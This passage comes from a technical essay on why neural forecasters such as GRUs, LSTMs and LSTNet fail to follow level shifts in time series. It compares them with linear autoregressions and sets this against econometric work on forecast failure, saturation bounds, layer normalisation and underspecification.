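In the simulation by Lai and colleagues, the mean of the noise rises by $\mu_0$ at each step. A forecaster that knew the true weights of that process but used a fixed constant would make an error equal to the current noise minus the constant. Each step would therefore add $\mu_0$ to the average error, and nothing would later remove it. The formula above gives the same answer, because the level eventually moves by $\mu_0/(1-S)$ and the forecast misses a fraction $1-S$ of that, which is $\mu_0$.

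In the earlier example, there is one weight of 0.9 and $\mu_0 = 1$, and the level is 0, 10 and 20 in training and 30 in the fourth block. A model with the true weight, and a constant of 1 to match the average noise in training, forecasts 28 in the fourth block, which is 2 too low. Its forecast is 3 too low in the fifth block and 4 too low in the sixth. So even with the correct weights, a linear model would fall further behind with each block in the experiment it is known for doing well in.

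Least squares would not find the correct weights, however, because shifts in the training data push the estimated coefficient towards 1, as both Balke and Castle and colleagues show. For an AR(1) fitted to long stretches at several levels, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance around each level and $B$ the variance of the levels themselves. The series then has total variance $\sigma^2 + B$, and the covariance between neighbouring values is $\phi\sigma^2 + B$, so the estimate $\hat S$ satisfies

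$$1 - \hat S = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + B} .$$

In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 5.26 and $B$ is 66.7, which gives $\hat S = 0.993$. The average forecast in the fourth block is then 29.85, an error of 0.15, compared with 2 under the true weight. Twelve steps ahead, the forecast keeps 92 per cent of the distance from the training mean, instead of 28 per cent. Forecasts within a level become about 2 per cent less accurate, which is a small loss by comparison. The linear model therefore follows later level shifts well because its fitted weights differ from the true weights within each level.

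LSTNet's linear part may have had high weights on the electricity data for a second reason. All 321 customers share the same autoregressive weights and constant, so differences in their average consumption affect the fit just as level differences within one series do. This could explain how the linear part followed a jump 24 hours ahead. An AR(1) needs a coefficient of about 0.996 to carry 90 per cent of a shift that far. But the network's output layer can absorb differences between customers, which would weaken this effect, and Lai and colleagues penalised the autoregressive weights, which normally pulls them towards zero.

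### Shifts mistaken for persistence

Econometricians first met the effect as a problem for statistical tests. An autoregression whose weights sum to 1 has a unit root, which means that a shock to the series never fades. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests cannot rule out a unit root when a series fluctuates around a trend with a single break. Perron re-examined fourteen American macroeconomic series, treating the crash of 1929 as a one-time change in level, and the revised tests rejected the unit root for eleven of them. On this reading, most shocks to those series did fade, and the crash had made them look permanent.

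A break in level causes the tests less trouble than a break in the slope of a trend. Stock explains that the usual test fails at any sample size when a change of slope is left out of the model. When the mean shifts, the test gives the right answer if the sample is long enough, but it has little power if the shift is large. The formula for $\hat S$ shows why, since $1 - \hat S$ stays above zero as the sample grows but gets closer to zero as the shift grows. In the running example with a jump halfway through the sample, $1 - \hat S$ is 0.004, and a test needs a great many observations to distinguish that from zero.

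A bias that misleads a statistical test can improve a forecast. Castle and colleagues fitted an AR(1) to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which include the fall during the first Covid lockdown. The model fitted those two years very badly, but its one-step-ahead forecasts for the next eighteen months were good. Adding seven indicator variables for the disruptions made the fit excellent but the forecasts poor. They attribute the simple model's success to a coefficient driven towards 1, but the coefficient they report is 0.796, so that can be only part of the explanation.

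They estimated a model of British wage growth on data from 1862 to 2009, with inflation and unemployment as inputs, and used it to forecast 2010 to 2018. Adding variables for past breaks and outliers reduced the typical error within the sample from 3.8 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised the forecast error from 1.89 to 3.36. A plain AR(1) had a forecast error of 1.68. The wage model is not an autoregression, so the coefficient-sum formula does not apply to it directly, but the example shows again that modelling past breaks better can make forecasts worse.

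### Forecast failure in econometrics

The machine-learning papers present the linear part as the remedy for changing levels. In econometrics, a linear model with a fixed mean is the standard example of the problem. The running example can also be written as

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -0.1\,(y_{t-1} - 100) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

which is an equilibrium-correction model: each change closes a tenth of the gap between the series and its mean. Many macroeconomic forecasting models have this form, with several variables and with long-run relations between them in place of the single mean. Clements and Hendry show that after a shift in the equilibrium, such a model repeats the same average error at every forecast. The error equals the size of the shift times the speed of correction, here $50 \times 0.1 = 5$. The model goes on forecasting a fall from 150 that never comes. They find that any model with a well-defined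 long-run mean is vulnerable, including popular models of volatility.

The arithmetic is the same in both literatures, but the comparison differs. Lai and colleagues compare the linear model with a network whose forecasts barely move when the level does. Clements and Hendry compare it with forecasting methods that don't revert to a mean, such as repeating the last value or the last change.

By that second standard, the autoregression loses its advantage after a fairly small shift. If the level moves by $d$, an AR(1) with coefficient $\phi$ has mean squared error $\sigma^2(1-\phi^{2h}) + (1-\phi^h)^2 d^2$ at $h$ steps ahead, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the series. Repeating the last value has error $2\sigma^2(1-\phi^h)$. The two are equal when $d = \sigma$, whatever the coefficient or the horizon, and for larger shifts repeating the last value is more accurate. In the running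 example, $\sigma$ is 5 and the shift is 50.

### Differencing and intercept correction

One remedy keeps the estimated weights but applies them to changes in the series, which removes the constant. For an AR(1), this differenced forecast is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + \phi\,(y_t - y_{t-1}) .$$

Another remedy is intercept correction, which *Seeing into the Future* describes as adding a recent forecast error to the model's constant to put the forecast back on track. With the latest error added, an AR(1) forecasts $c + \phi y_t + (y_t - c - \phi y_{t-1})$. The constants cancel, which gives the differenced forecast again.

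How well these devices work depends on the kind of change. The table gives the average one-step error (outcome minus forecast) in the running example. The gradual shift comes from raising the constant from 10 to 15.

| Event | Forecast | 1st value | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift of 50 | Fixed autoregression | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Last value | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Differenced autoregression | 50 | −45 | 0 | 0 |
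| Gradual shift | Fixed autoregression | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Last value | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.65 |
| | Differenced autoregression | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One value recorded 50 too high | Fixed autoregression | 50 | −45 | 0 | 0 |
| | Last value | 50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| | Differenced autoregression | 50 | −95 | 45 | 0 |

Differencing is ideal for the gradual shift, the kind econometricians usually analyse. Under a sudden shift it first overshoots to 195, because it extrapolates a jump that will not recur. It does worst with a recording error. In *Robust approaches to forecasting* (2015), Castle, Clements and Hendry derive the bias and variance of such methods under measurement errors, one-off impulses and level shifts.

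Differencing also makes forecasts less accurate when the level does not move, because each forecast carries the previous period's noise as well as the new noise. Clements and Hendry show that this doubles the contribution of noise to the error variance. In the running example, the standard deviation of the error rises from 2.18 to 3.08. After a shift, once the overshoot has passed, differencing is therefore more accurate than the fixed autoregression only if the shift was larger than about 22. An intercept correction that averages the last four errors lowers the standard deviation to 2.44, but after a sudden jump of 50 the forecast overshoots by 7.5 to 11.25 for four steps in a row.

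Simulations by Castle and colleagues show the same trade-off. For each of several designs, they generated 10,000 series of 45 observations with two breaks per series. The breaks changed the constant in some designs and the autoregressive coefficient in others. The robust one-step forecasts had much smaller errors than the conventional ones in about half the cases. In other cases the robust adjustment was unnecessary and made forecasts worse, even those from a model with the correct form and break dates.

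Clements and Hendry explain that such crude devices do well after a shift because the last observed change already reflects every influence on the series, including the new level and any variables the forecaster has left out. The forecaster therefore doesn't have to identify what happened. They also concede that repeating the last change hardly counts as forecasting, since it only tracks outcomes after the event.

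### When the weights themselves change

All of this assumes that the pattern around the level stays the same after the shift, but a change in the weights can also move the level. In one of the designs by Castle and colleagues, the constant stays at 5 while the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.4, which lowers the mean from 50 to 8.3. An AR(1) fitted before the change would forecast 12.5 on average after it. The error is again a tenth of the shift, but the old coefficient would also greatly overstate how persistent the fluctuations around the new mean are.

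Clements and Hendry note that a change in the weights causes no average error if the mean is zero before and after. It does make individual forecasts less accurate. Bennett and Clarkson (2022) isolate this case in *Time Series Prediction under Distribution Shift using Differentiable Forgetting*. They generated series of 3,000 values, each equal to a coefficient times the previous value plus noise with standard deviation 0.05. In one setting, the coefficient was 0.9 for the first thousand steps, −0.9 for the next thousand and 0.9 for the rest. In another, it drifted steadily from 1 to −1. In a third, it switched at random between −0.5 and 0.9, and in a fourth it stayed at −0.5.

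All the methods used a linear model that forecast from the last three values, with no constant, and were tested on the final 25 values. They differed only in how they weighted the training data. The ordinary fit weighted all past data equally, and the window fit used only recent data. Bennett and Clarkson's method learned how quickly to discount older data by minimising the error on the last hundred values before the test. The table shows mean squared errors in thousandths, averaged over 192 repetitions; the noise alone accounts for 2.5.

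| Coefficient | Ordinary fit | Recent window | Learned discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between 0.9 and −0.9 | 4.00 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| Drifts from 1 to −1 | 17.2 | 3.10 | 2.80 |
| Switches at random between −0.5 and 0.9 | 4.20 | 4.63 | 4.39 |
| Constant | 2.54 | 2.57 | 2.57 |

The ordinary fit in the first row did better than one might expect from data with opposite rules, because values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.81 under both rules ($0.9^2 = (-0.9)^2$). The best single set of three weights therefore puts about 0.80 on the value two steps back, and its expected error is 3.9, close to the 4.00 in the experiment. A model with only the latest value as input would give it a weight of about 0.27, between 0.9 and −0.9, and have an error of 7.7.

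Under steady drift there was no such common part, and the ordinary fit had nearly seven times the unavoidable error from noise. An ARIMA model did little better, at 13.4. Discounting old data removed most of the excess error, but it amounts to refitting the model as the rule changes. In the last two rows, where the coefficient was constant or switched at random, the ordinary fit did slightly better than either alternative.

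These fits used at least some data from the rule that applied during the test. A linear model trained only on a coefficient of 0.9 and then frozen would do much worse after a switch to −0.9. Its forecasts would have the wrong sign, and its expected squared error would be 0.045, 3.4 times that of always forecasting zero. Neighbouring values mostly share a sign under the first rule and mostly alternate under the second. A recurrent network can use this difference to identify the current rule, as in the switching series of Ilhan and colleagues, but the frozen linear model cannot.

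## Networks whose output is bounded

A linear autoregression can forecast arbitrarily high values if the values in its window move far enough in the right direction. A GRU with $\tanh$ candidates cannot forecast above a limit set by its weights, which are fixed when training ends, so it cannot follow a series that settles above that limit. This is saturation, the flattening of a network's output as its input grows, and it is the simplest explanation for the failure to track level shifts. It is easy to prove that the limit exists, but the proof does not show that it lies anywhere near the training data.

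### The ceiling on a GRU's forecast

Each new hidden value of a GRU is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, and a $\tanh$ candidate lies between −1 and 1. If the old value is also in that interval, so is the average. Networks usually start from a hidden state of zero, so every later value stays in the interval, whatever the inputs are. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove this for single GRUs and for GRUs stacked in layers. They also show that a state starting outside the interval enters it in a finite number of steps. *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction* (2026) contains the same proof by induction for networks that start at zero.

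Because no hidden value exceeds 1 in size, the forecast $\hat y = w^\top h + d$ from a linear output layer satisfies

$$d - \sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \hat y \;\le\; d + \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The forecast reaches the upper end only if every hidden value is 1 or −1 with the same sign as its weight, so the highest forecast a network can produce is usually lower. An LSTM with a linear output layer has the same kind of limit, since each hidden value is a gate times a $\tanh$.

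Suppose the output layer takes in 100 hidden values, its weights average 0.1 in absolute value, and its constant is zero. The forecast then cannot be more than 10 training standard deviations from the training mean. In the running example, it stays between 50 and 150.

Bonassi and colleagues treat a bounded state as useful because they model physical systems for automatic control, where an engineer wants a guarantee that the model's state cannot grow without limit. Their bound on the hidden values does not depend on inputs being scaled to lie between −1 and 1, but their further stability results do. A level shift can break that assumption, as when a value of 150 enters the network as 10.

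### A network with one hidden value

A very small GRU shows what saturation looks like. Let $x = (y_t - 100)/5$ be the standardised last value. Give the GRU one hidden value, an input weight of 1/3, no weight on the old state, a constant large enough to hold the update gate near 1, and an output weight of 3. In standard deviations from the training mean, its forecast is

$$3\tanh(x/3).$$

Within two standard deviations of the mean this is close to a straight line. From 105 the network forecasts 104.8, when the best forecast is 104.5, and from 110 it forecasts 108.7, when the best is 109. Its root mean squared error across the old level is 2.20, too close to the minimum of 2.18 to suggest a problem.

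After the jump to 150, the network forecasts 115. Its forecast barely changes with the series, from 114.9 when the series is at 140 to 115.0 when it is at 160, so it misses the fluctuations around the new level as well as the level itself. Its root mean squared error is about 35, against 5.45 for the linear autoregression. Any further rise in the level increases the network's error by the same amount. At a level of 200, it would still forecast 115, while the linear model would forecast 190.

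The two models' forecasts are much closer at longer horizons. Feeding the network's forecasts back into its window gives 115, 111.4, 109.6 and so on, down to 105 at twelve steps. The linear model forecasts 114 at twelve steps, so the gap has shrunk to 9 from 30 at one step. Both forecasts are far below the true level.

### The theorem of Leisch, Trapletti and Hornik

Leisch and colleagues worked out in 1998 what a bounded output implies for a whole series. They consider an autoregression whose forecast comes from a feed-forward network, with or without direct linear connections from input to output, which they call shortcuts:

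$$y_t = \gamma_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_i \beta_i \tanh\!\big(\alpha_i + a_i^\top \mathbf{y}_{t-1}\big) + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_{t-1}$ is the window of the last $p$ values, the $c_j$ are the shortcut weights, and the remaining Greek letters and the vectors $a_i$ are the network's other weights. The noise terms are independent draws from one distribution, which must have a finite mean absolute value and a density that is positive everywhere, as the normal distribution does.

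Without shortcuts, the series is asymptotically stationary whatever the other weights are, meaning that its distribution converges to the same fixed distribution from any starting point. With shortcuts, the same holds as long as the linear part would be stable on its own, which means that $1 - c_1u - \dots - c_pu^p$ has no real or complex root $u$ with $|u| \le 1$. For a single lag, the condition is $|c_1| < 1$. The condition does not depend on the hidden units' weights $\beta_i$.

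The proof uses a 1985 theorem by Chan and Tong. Leisch and colleagues split the forecast function into the shortcuts, which double when the input doubles, and the hidden units, whose total stays within a fixed range. Far from zero, that total is too small to matter. If the shortcuts alone would shrink any starting value towards zero, the full series also drifts back towards the middle. Because the noise can take any value, the series can move from any region to any other and cannot get stuck in a cycle. Together these conditions make the distribution converge at a geometric rate. Without shortcuts the argument is almost immediate, because the next value is a bounded number plus noise, however extreme the previous values were.

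Leisch and colleagues summarise this by saying that only the shortcut weights determine whether the series is stationary, which is slightly too strong on the boundary. The series $y_t = y_{t-1} - 0.5\tanh(y_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$, with normal noise, has a shortcut weight of exactly 1 but is still stationary, because the hidden unit pulls it back towards zero by nearly 0.5 per step whenever it is far away.

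The theorem describes the series a network would generate if it ran on its own output plus noise, not its forecasts of observed data. It is relevant to forecasting because a network that can generate only stationary series is the wrong model for a random walk, whatever its weights. The theorem also holds for deeper networks with bounded output, so it covers a $\tanh$ GRU that forecasts from a fixed window.

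The theorem also covers radial basis networks, whose hidden units respond only to inputs near a chosen centre. Far from every centre, such a network forecasts its constant $\gamma_0$. The theorem therefore applies whether a bounded network levels off at the edge of its range, as the one-unit GRU does, or returns to a value in the middle.

### Two tests on random walks

Leisch and colleagues first trained a network without shortcuts on a random walk. It had one input, the current value, and two hidden units. The best forecast repeats that input, so the network had to learn a straight line, which it could approximate over the range of the training data. Nothing looked wrong on the first half of the test set, and only the second half showed that the network had not learned to repeat the current value. They point out that even an independent test set would have missed the fault if it had ended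 halfway. Testing on held-out data is the usual check on a trained network, but it misses this fault if the held-out values stay inside the range where the network works. Training on the step-to-step changes would have avoided the problem.

Their other test added a strong nonlinear pull to a random walk:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + 500\,\sigma''(y_{t-1}/5) + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function and the noise has standard deviation 1. The extra term pushes positive values down and negative values up. The push peaks at about 48 when the series is 6.6 away from zero, which throws it well past zero to the other side. Beyond 50 in either direction the push is almost nothing and the series behaves like an ordinary random walk.

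They trained two networks with six hidden units on 10,000 values of this series, one with a shortcut and one without. Both learned the complicated part near zero, but only the network with the shortcut also followed the straight line further out. Its shortcut weight was 0.9985 (the true value is 1), so a shift of 1,000 far from zero would leave its prediction about 1.5 behind. *Stationarity and Stability of Autoregressive Neural Network Processes*, the published version of the work, omits both tests and recommends making a series stationary before training wherever possible, for example by differencing it.

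The shortcut weight is accurate partly because of the data. A random walk of 10,000 steps covers a wide range, including long stretches where the hidden units contribute nothing and only the shortcut can fit the series. A series that stays at one level has no such stretches. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, simulated the smallest case, with one lag, one $\tanh$ unit and one shortcut, using stable shortcut weights between 0.2 and 0.8. Even with 1,000 values per series and the true weights as the starting point, the fitting procedure often failed to converge, and some estimates came out near ±100. When the hidden unit and the shortcut pushed in the same direction, an ordinary AR(1) fitted the data almost as well as the true model did, because a straight line and the $\tanh$ curve are nearly the same function over a narrow range.

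After a level shift they are very different. In the running example, the shortcut and the hidden unit of the network $0.45x + 1.5\tanh(x/3)$ contribute about equally at the old level, where its error is 2.19. From 150 it forecasts 130, midway between the saturating network's 115 and the linear model's 145. A linear path therefore helps only to the extent that training gives it weight. Training can also give it too much weight. Thielbar and Dickey mention a 2005 comparison by Teräsvirta in which autoregressive networks fitted without constraints tended to give explosive forecasts. Bounded hidden units cannot explode on their own, so the growth must have come through the linear part.

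### Layer normalisation

Many newer networks use ReLU or similar functions in place of $\tanh$, but they often contain layer normalisation, which also limits the output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's unit values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation. Both statistics are calculated across the units of the layer, not across the time steps of the window.

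A layer with three units is enough to show the effect. Let the units compute $2x+1$, $-x$ and $-x-1$ from the standardised input $x$.

| Input | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −1, −2 | 1.39, −0.46, −0.93 |
| 10 | 21, −10, −11 | 1.41, −0.67, −0.74 |
| 1,000 | 2001, −1000, −1001 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |

The normalised values hardly change between inputs of 10 and 1,000, so later layers can respond little to the difference. For large inputs, the normalised values preserve only the sign of $x$.

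In any finite network where every path to the output passes through such a layer, some limit on the output follows at once, because the normalised values have a fixed total size. How high it is depends on the weights after that layer. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, derive a limit that takes training into account. They study networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers, where gradient descent has a known end point. Averaged over the random starting weights, the trained network's output for a new input $x$ is

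$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y ,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and targets. The function $\Theta$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output at another. The output is therefore a weighted sum of kernel values, with weights that depend only on the training set. If the kernel stays bounded as $x$ moves away, the output does too.

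A single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the kernel bounded, because the kernel becomes a ratio of two quantities that grow at the same rate. The expected output then has a finite limit for any training set. Without layer normalisation, the kernel of a ReLU network grows with its input, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that the expected output has no finite limit for at least one training set. They do not prove that this happens for every ReLU network on every training set.

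The result assumes that the network is trained to convergence on squared error with small steps, and that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ is above zero. The bound rises with the number of training points, the size of the largest target and the inverse of that eigenvalue. Two nearly identical training inputs make the eigenvalue very small, and windows from a series that fluctuates around one level are often nearly identical. In forecasting, the bound could therefore be far above any value the series takes. Ziomek and colleagues say that it covers the worst case and may be loose on average.

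They also show that the result depends on the training process. Some weights that fit the training data as well as possible give outputs beyond any limit one sets, even with layer normalisation in the network. Gradient descent from a random start rules these weights out.

To check the theory on networks of ordinary size, Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on three one-dimensional functions (a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic). They ran each test from five random starts. Outside the training range, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued in a straight line along the local trend, while the outputs of those with it soon flattened out. Results were similar whether the normalisation came before the first hidden layer, the last or all of them.

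On the straight line, the network should continue the trend rather than flatten out. The same applies to a shifted series, where the forecast should keep rising with the input. Flattening helps on some other problems. In another test, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then predicted a measure of structural similarity for larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation before every hidden layer explained 0.50 of the variance, compared with 0.31 for networks without any, though the two were almost equal on small proteins, at 0.60 and 0.58. Ziomek and colleagues accept that a bounded extrapolation need not be correct. Transformers usually contain layer normalisation, so replacing a recurrent network with a transformer does not in itself remove the bound on the output.

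### How high the ceiling is

The one-unit GRU failed at 150 because its ceiling was at 115, and its ceiling was at 115 because of the weights chosen for it. Other weights in the same network fit the old level equally well or slightly better:

| Forecast in standard deviations | Lowest and highest possible forecast | Error at the old level | Forecast from 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\tanh(x/3)$ | 85 and 115 | 2.20 | 115.0 |
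| $9\tanh(x/10)$ | 55 and 145 | 2.18 | 134.3 |
| $27\tanh(x/30)$ | −35 and 235 | 2.18 | 143.4 |
| $0.9x$ (linear) | None | 2.18 | 145.0 |

The networks with output weights of 3 and 27 are both bounded, but after the jump the one with a weight of 27 is within 2 of the linear model. So a $\tanh$ GRU can represent a good response to a shift of this size. It cannot do so for shifts of every size, because its output has a fixed ceiling, and any fixed ceiling is too low for some shifts. The bound does not explain why training would settle on a low ceiling rather than a high one.

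Training can set the upper bound on a network's output very high if the training data include values that high. The logistic network in Aser and Firuzan's simulation also had bounded output, but it forecast well at a far higher level, which its training sample had included.

If saturation is the cause, forecasts after an upward shift should sit above the old mean, at the top of the network's range, and barely fluctuate. They should also be the same after a shift of 50 as after a shift of 100. If the forecasts return to the old mean of 100, saturation is not the cause. One trained GRU and a few shifts of different sizes would be enough to test this, but the graph from the simulation by Lai and colleagues shows only one series.

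### ReLU candidates and closed gates

The averaging argument fails for the ReLU candidates that Lai and colleagues describe in LSTNet, so their plot of the electricity customer seems to be evidence against the saturation explanation.

The released code may not match that description. Lai and colleagues wrote it for the software library PyTorch, whose standard GRU uses $\tanh$. A copy of the model code on a Chinese programming blog, under the title *LSTNet*, uses this standard GRU for both recurrent layers, as does the separate implementation in the library sensai. If the copy is faithful and the published results came from the same code, LSTNet's recurrent part was bounded, and the electricity plot is no longer evidence against saturation. By default, the copied code also passes the sum of the network's and the autoregression's outputs through a logistic function, which would cap the linear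 part too, although another setting switches this off. Lai and colleagues do not state which candidate function the plain GRU in their simulation used.

Even a GRU with ReLU candidates can fail to respond to a high level, because its gates are still logistic functions of the input and can nearly close when the input is large. For example, suppose a hidden value starts at zero, with candidate $\max(0, x)$ and update gate $\sigma(-x)$. An input of 1 gives a gate of 0.27, and the hidden value reaches 1.00 after 24 such inputs. An input of 10 gives a gate of 0.000045, so after 24 inputs the hidden value is only 0.01, although the candidate was 10 every time.

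This network's output has no fixed upper limit, since a different gate weight would let the hidden value grow with the input. But its forecast returns to the output layer's constant, which for standardised data would normally be close to the old mean. That fits the description of a network stuck near its training level better than saturation does. Lai and colleagues report no gate values, so it is unknown whether LSTNet's gates closed in this way. Training at a single level would not have prevented this, because a gate that closes only at values absent from the training data does not increase the training error.

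## Why training on one level does not fix the response to another

Training does not penalise behaviour that a network shows only on unfamiliar inputs, such as closing its gates. A second explanation of the failure is therefore that the network's response to a new level may be an accident of how it was built and trained. This explanation applies even if the network's output has no upper limit.

### The window mean and the deviations from it

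Any window can be split into its mean $\bar y$ and the deviations $\delta_i = y_i - \bar y$. Once the window contains only values from after a level shift, the mean is the only unfamiliar part of the input, because the shift does not change the deviations.

Before the jump, the window mean varies little. In the running example, a single value has a standard deviation of 5, but the mean of 24 neighbouring values has a standard deviation of only 3.55, because highs and lows partly cancel. The jump is 14 times that size, while about 95 per cent of training windows have a mean between 93 and 107. For a window of 168 values, a week of hourly data, the standard deviation of the mean falls to 1.63, so the jump is 31 standard deviations.

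The best forecast at the old level is $10 + 0.9\,y_t$, or $10 + 0.9\,\bar y + 0.9\,\delta_t$ after the split. Training has to find out how the forecast should depend on $\bar y$ from means between about 93 and 107, and the network then has to use the answer at 150. Very different rules pass that test:

| Forecast | Error at the old level | Average forecast after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| $10 + 0.9\,y_t$ | 2.18 | 145 |
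| $\bar y + 0.9\,\delta_t$ | 2.21 | 150 |
| $10 + 0.9\,y_t$ if $\bar y$ is between 80 and 120, otherwise 100 | 2.18 | 100 |

The rule in the last row is contrived, but training error cannot exclude it, because the mean of a 24-value window leaves that band less than once in fifty million windows. Any other number could replace the 100. The rule that follows the whole jump has the largest error of the three at the old level, because it estimates the level from each window, while the other two treat the level as known. A wrong response therefore fits the training data slightly better.

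### How much the training data can settle

Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how well any procedure could choose between two such rules. Suppose the rules differ by $\epsilon$ in root mean square over the training inputs, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and there are $n$ observations. For at least one of the two rules, the procedure then chooses correctly with probability at most

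$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A result near 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The limit applies to training error, held-out error and cross-validation alike, because all of them use data from the same range.

The linear rule and the earlier saturating network $9\tanh(x/10)$ forecast 145 and 134 from a value of 150, but at the old level they differ by only about 0.057, against noise of 2.18. The limit on how often any method can correctly identify which of the two produced the data is roughly 66 per cent with 1,000 observations and 90 per cent with 10,000. These figures are rough because the proof assumes independent inputs, whereas neighbouring windows overlap. For the first and last rules in the table, the limit stays at 50 per cent for any sample a forecaster could collect.

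A single observation at 150, outside the old range, would be enough to choose between those two rules, because they differ there by 45, about twenty times the noise. This is one reason why training on series at many levels can help.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers on the sine function only between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, where a polynomial of degree nine can follow almost the same curve. The network's error was 0.3 per cent inside that range and 156 per cent between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. An identical network that received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, instead of $x$, had an error of 0.3 per cent in both ranges. The researchers also gave the two curves to TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster, and it continued both as a sine wave. Its forecasts were within 10 per cent of the sine even when the data came from the polynomial. The data did not determine how the curve should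 continue, so the sine must have come from the model's earlier training.

A linear autoregression avoids the problem because it has the same slope at every level by assumption, so the small movements between 90 and 110 also determine its response at 150. With 1,000 training values, its forecast from 150 has a standard error of about 0.7. The forecast is reliable only if the relationship is a straight line, which data from one level cannot confirm. If the true relationship flattened out above 120, the standard error would be just as small, but the forecast would be badly wrong.

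### Ten standard deviations out

Standardising with training-set statistics turns 150 into an input of 10, but this does not cause the failure, because a network could standardise raw values itself by dividing its first weights by 5 and adjusting its constants. The standardised value does measure how extreme the jump is for the network. The same jump would be more extreme if the series had varied less. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5, the input would be 50, whereas the error of an AR(1) with coefficient 0.9 would still be 5.

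A GRU gate with a weight of 0.5 on the current input and no other terms moves between 0.27 and 0.73 at the old level, where most inputs lie between −2 and 2. At the new level, where most inputs lie between 8 and 12, it moves only between 0.982 and 0.998. If this is the update gate, the network replaces nearly its whole state at every step and loses the information from earlier in the window. With a weight of −0.5, the gate nearly closes, as in the earlier ReLU example. A $\tanh$ candidate with a weight of 0.5 lies between 0.9993 and 1 at the new level, so it also hardly changes as the input fluctuates around that level.

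Saturated gates are also hard to retrain. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the slope of the logistic function becomes exponentially small for large inputs, which leaves gradient descent with very small gradients. In the example above, the slope is about 38 times smaller at an input of 10 than at 0.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, measured something similar in an LSTM trained to predict river flow from weather in 196 Swiss catchments. They replaced the recorded rainfall on 201 very wet days with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the rain increased, a smaller share of it appeared as predicted flow. For one-day storms, the gates kept information about the extreme rain out of the network's memory, and many of the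 $\tanh$ functions were not saturated, although the researchers had expected them to be. The study shows that gates can fail in this way after ordinary training, though a day of heavy rain is not a lasting level shift, and rain is an input rather than the past of the forecast series.

Training can place the ceiling on a bounded network's output below or well above the largest value in the data. Baste and colleagues calculated that their LSTM could not predict more than 73 millimetres of flow a day, although the training data included a day with 183. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of logistic units on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, where the largest target is 9, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) states informally that $\tanh$ and logistic networks approach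 a constant exponentially fast near the border of the training range. Plateaus so far above the largest target suggest that this is too strong as a general rule.

### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

The training data do not determine how a network responds to another level, but gradient descent still ends at one particular function. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of which function this is for feed-forward ReLU networks on inputs far from the training data. As an input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually passes the last threshold at which a ReLU unit switches on or off. Beyond that point, the network's output changes linearly with distance from the origin.

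That follows from the architecture alone, and the last threshold could be very far away. Xu and colleagues show that training brings the straight part close to the data. For a direction $v$ and a distance $t$ from the origin, the slope over a further distance $h$ is

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h}.$$

They prove that this approaches a constant $\beta_v$ as $t$ grows, and that the difference shrinks at rate $O(1/t)$. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error. Like the theory of Ziomek and colleagues, it assumes infinite width and very small training steps.

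Ordinary networks behaved the same way. Xu and colleagues tried more than 2,000 combinations of dataset, network and training settings, with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 outputs along each from the edge of the training data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. More than 96 per cent of the lines had an $R^2$ above 0.99. The outputs were therefore nearly straight, but their slopes could still be wrong, and the networks extrapolated badly on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

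When the true function is linear, the slope can also be right if the training data cover every direction from the origin in one connected region. Under the same assumptions as before, the network then converges to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. In theory, $2d$ examples are enough for $d$ inputs if one lies along each of $d$ perpendicular directions and one lies opposite each of these.

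Experiments on linear functions with up to 32 inputs agreed with this. The training inputs lay within 5 or 10 of zero and the test inputs within 20 or 50. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions, but much larger when one input stayed at 0.1 throughout training or when some inputs were only positive or only negative.

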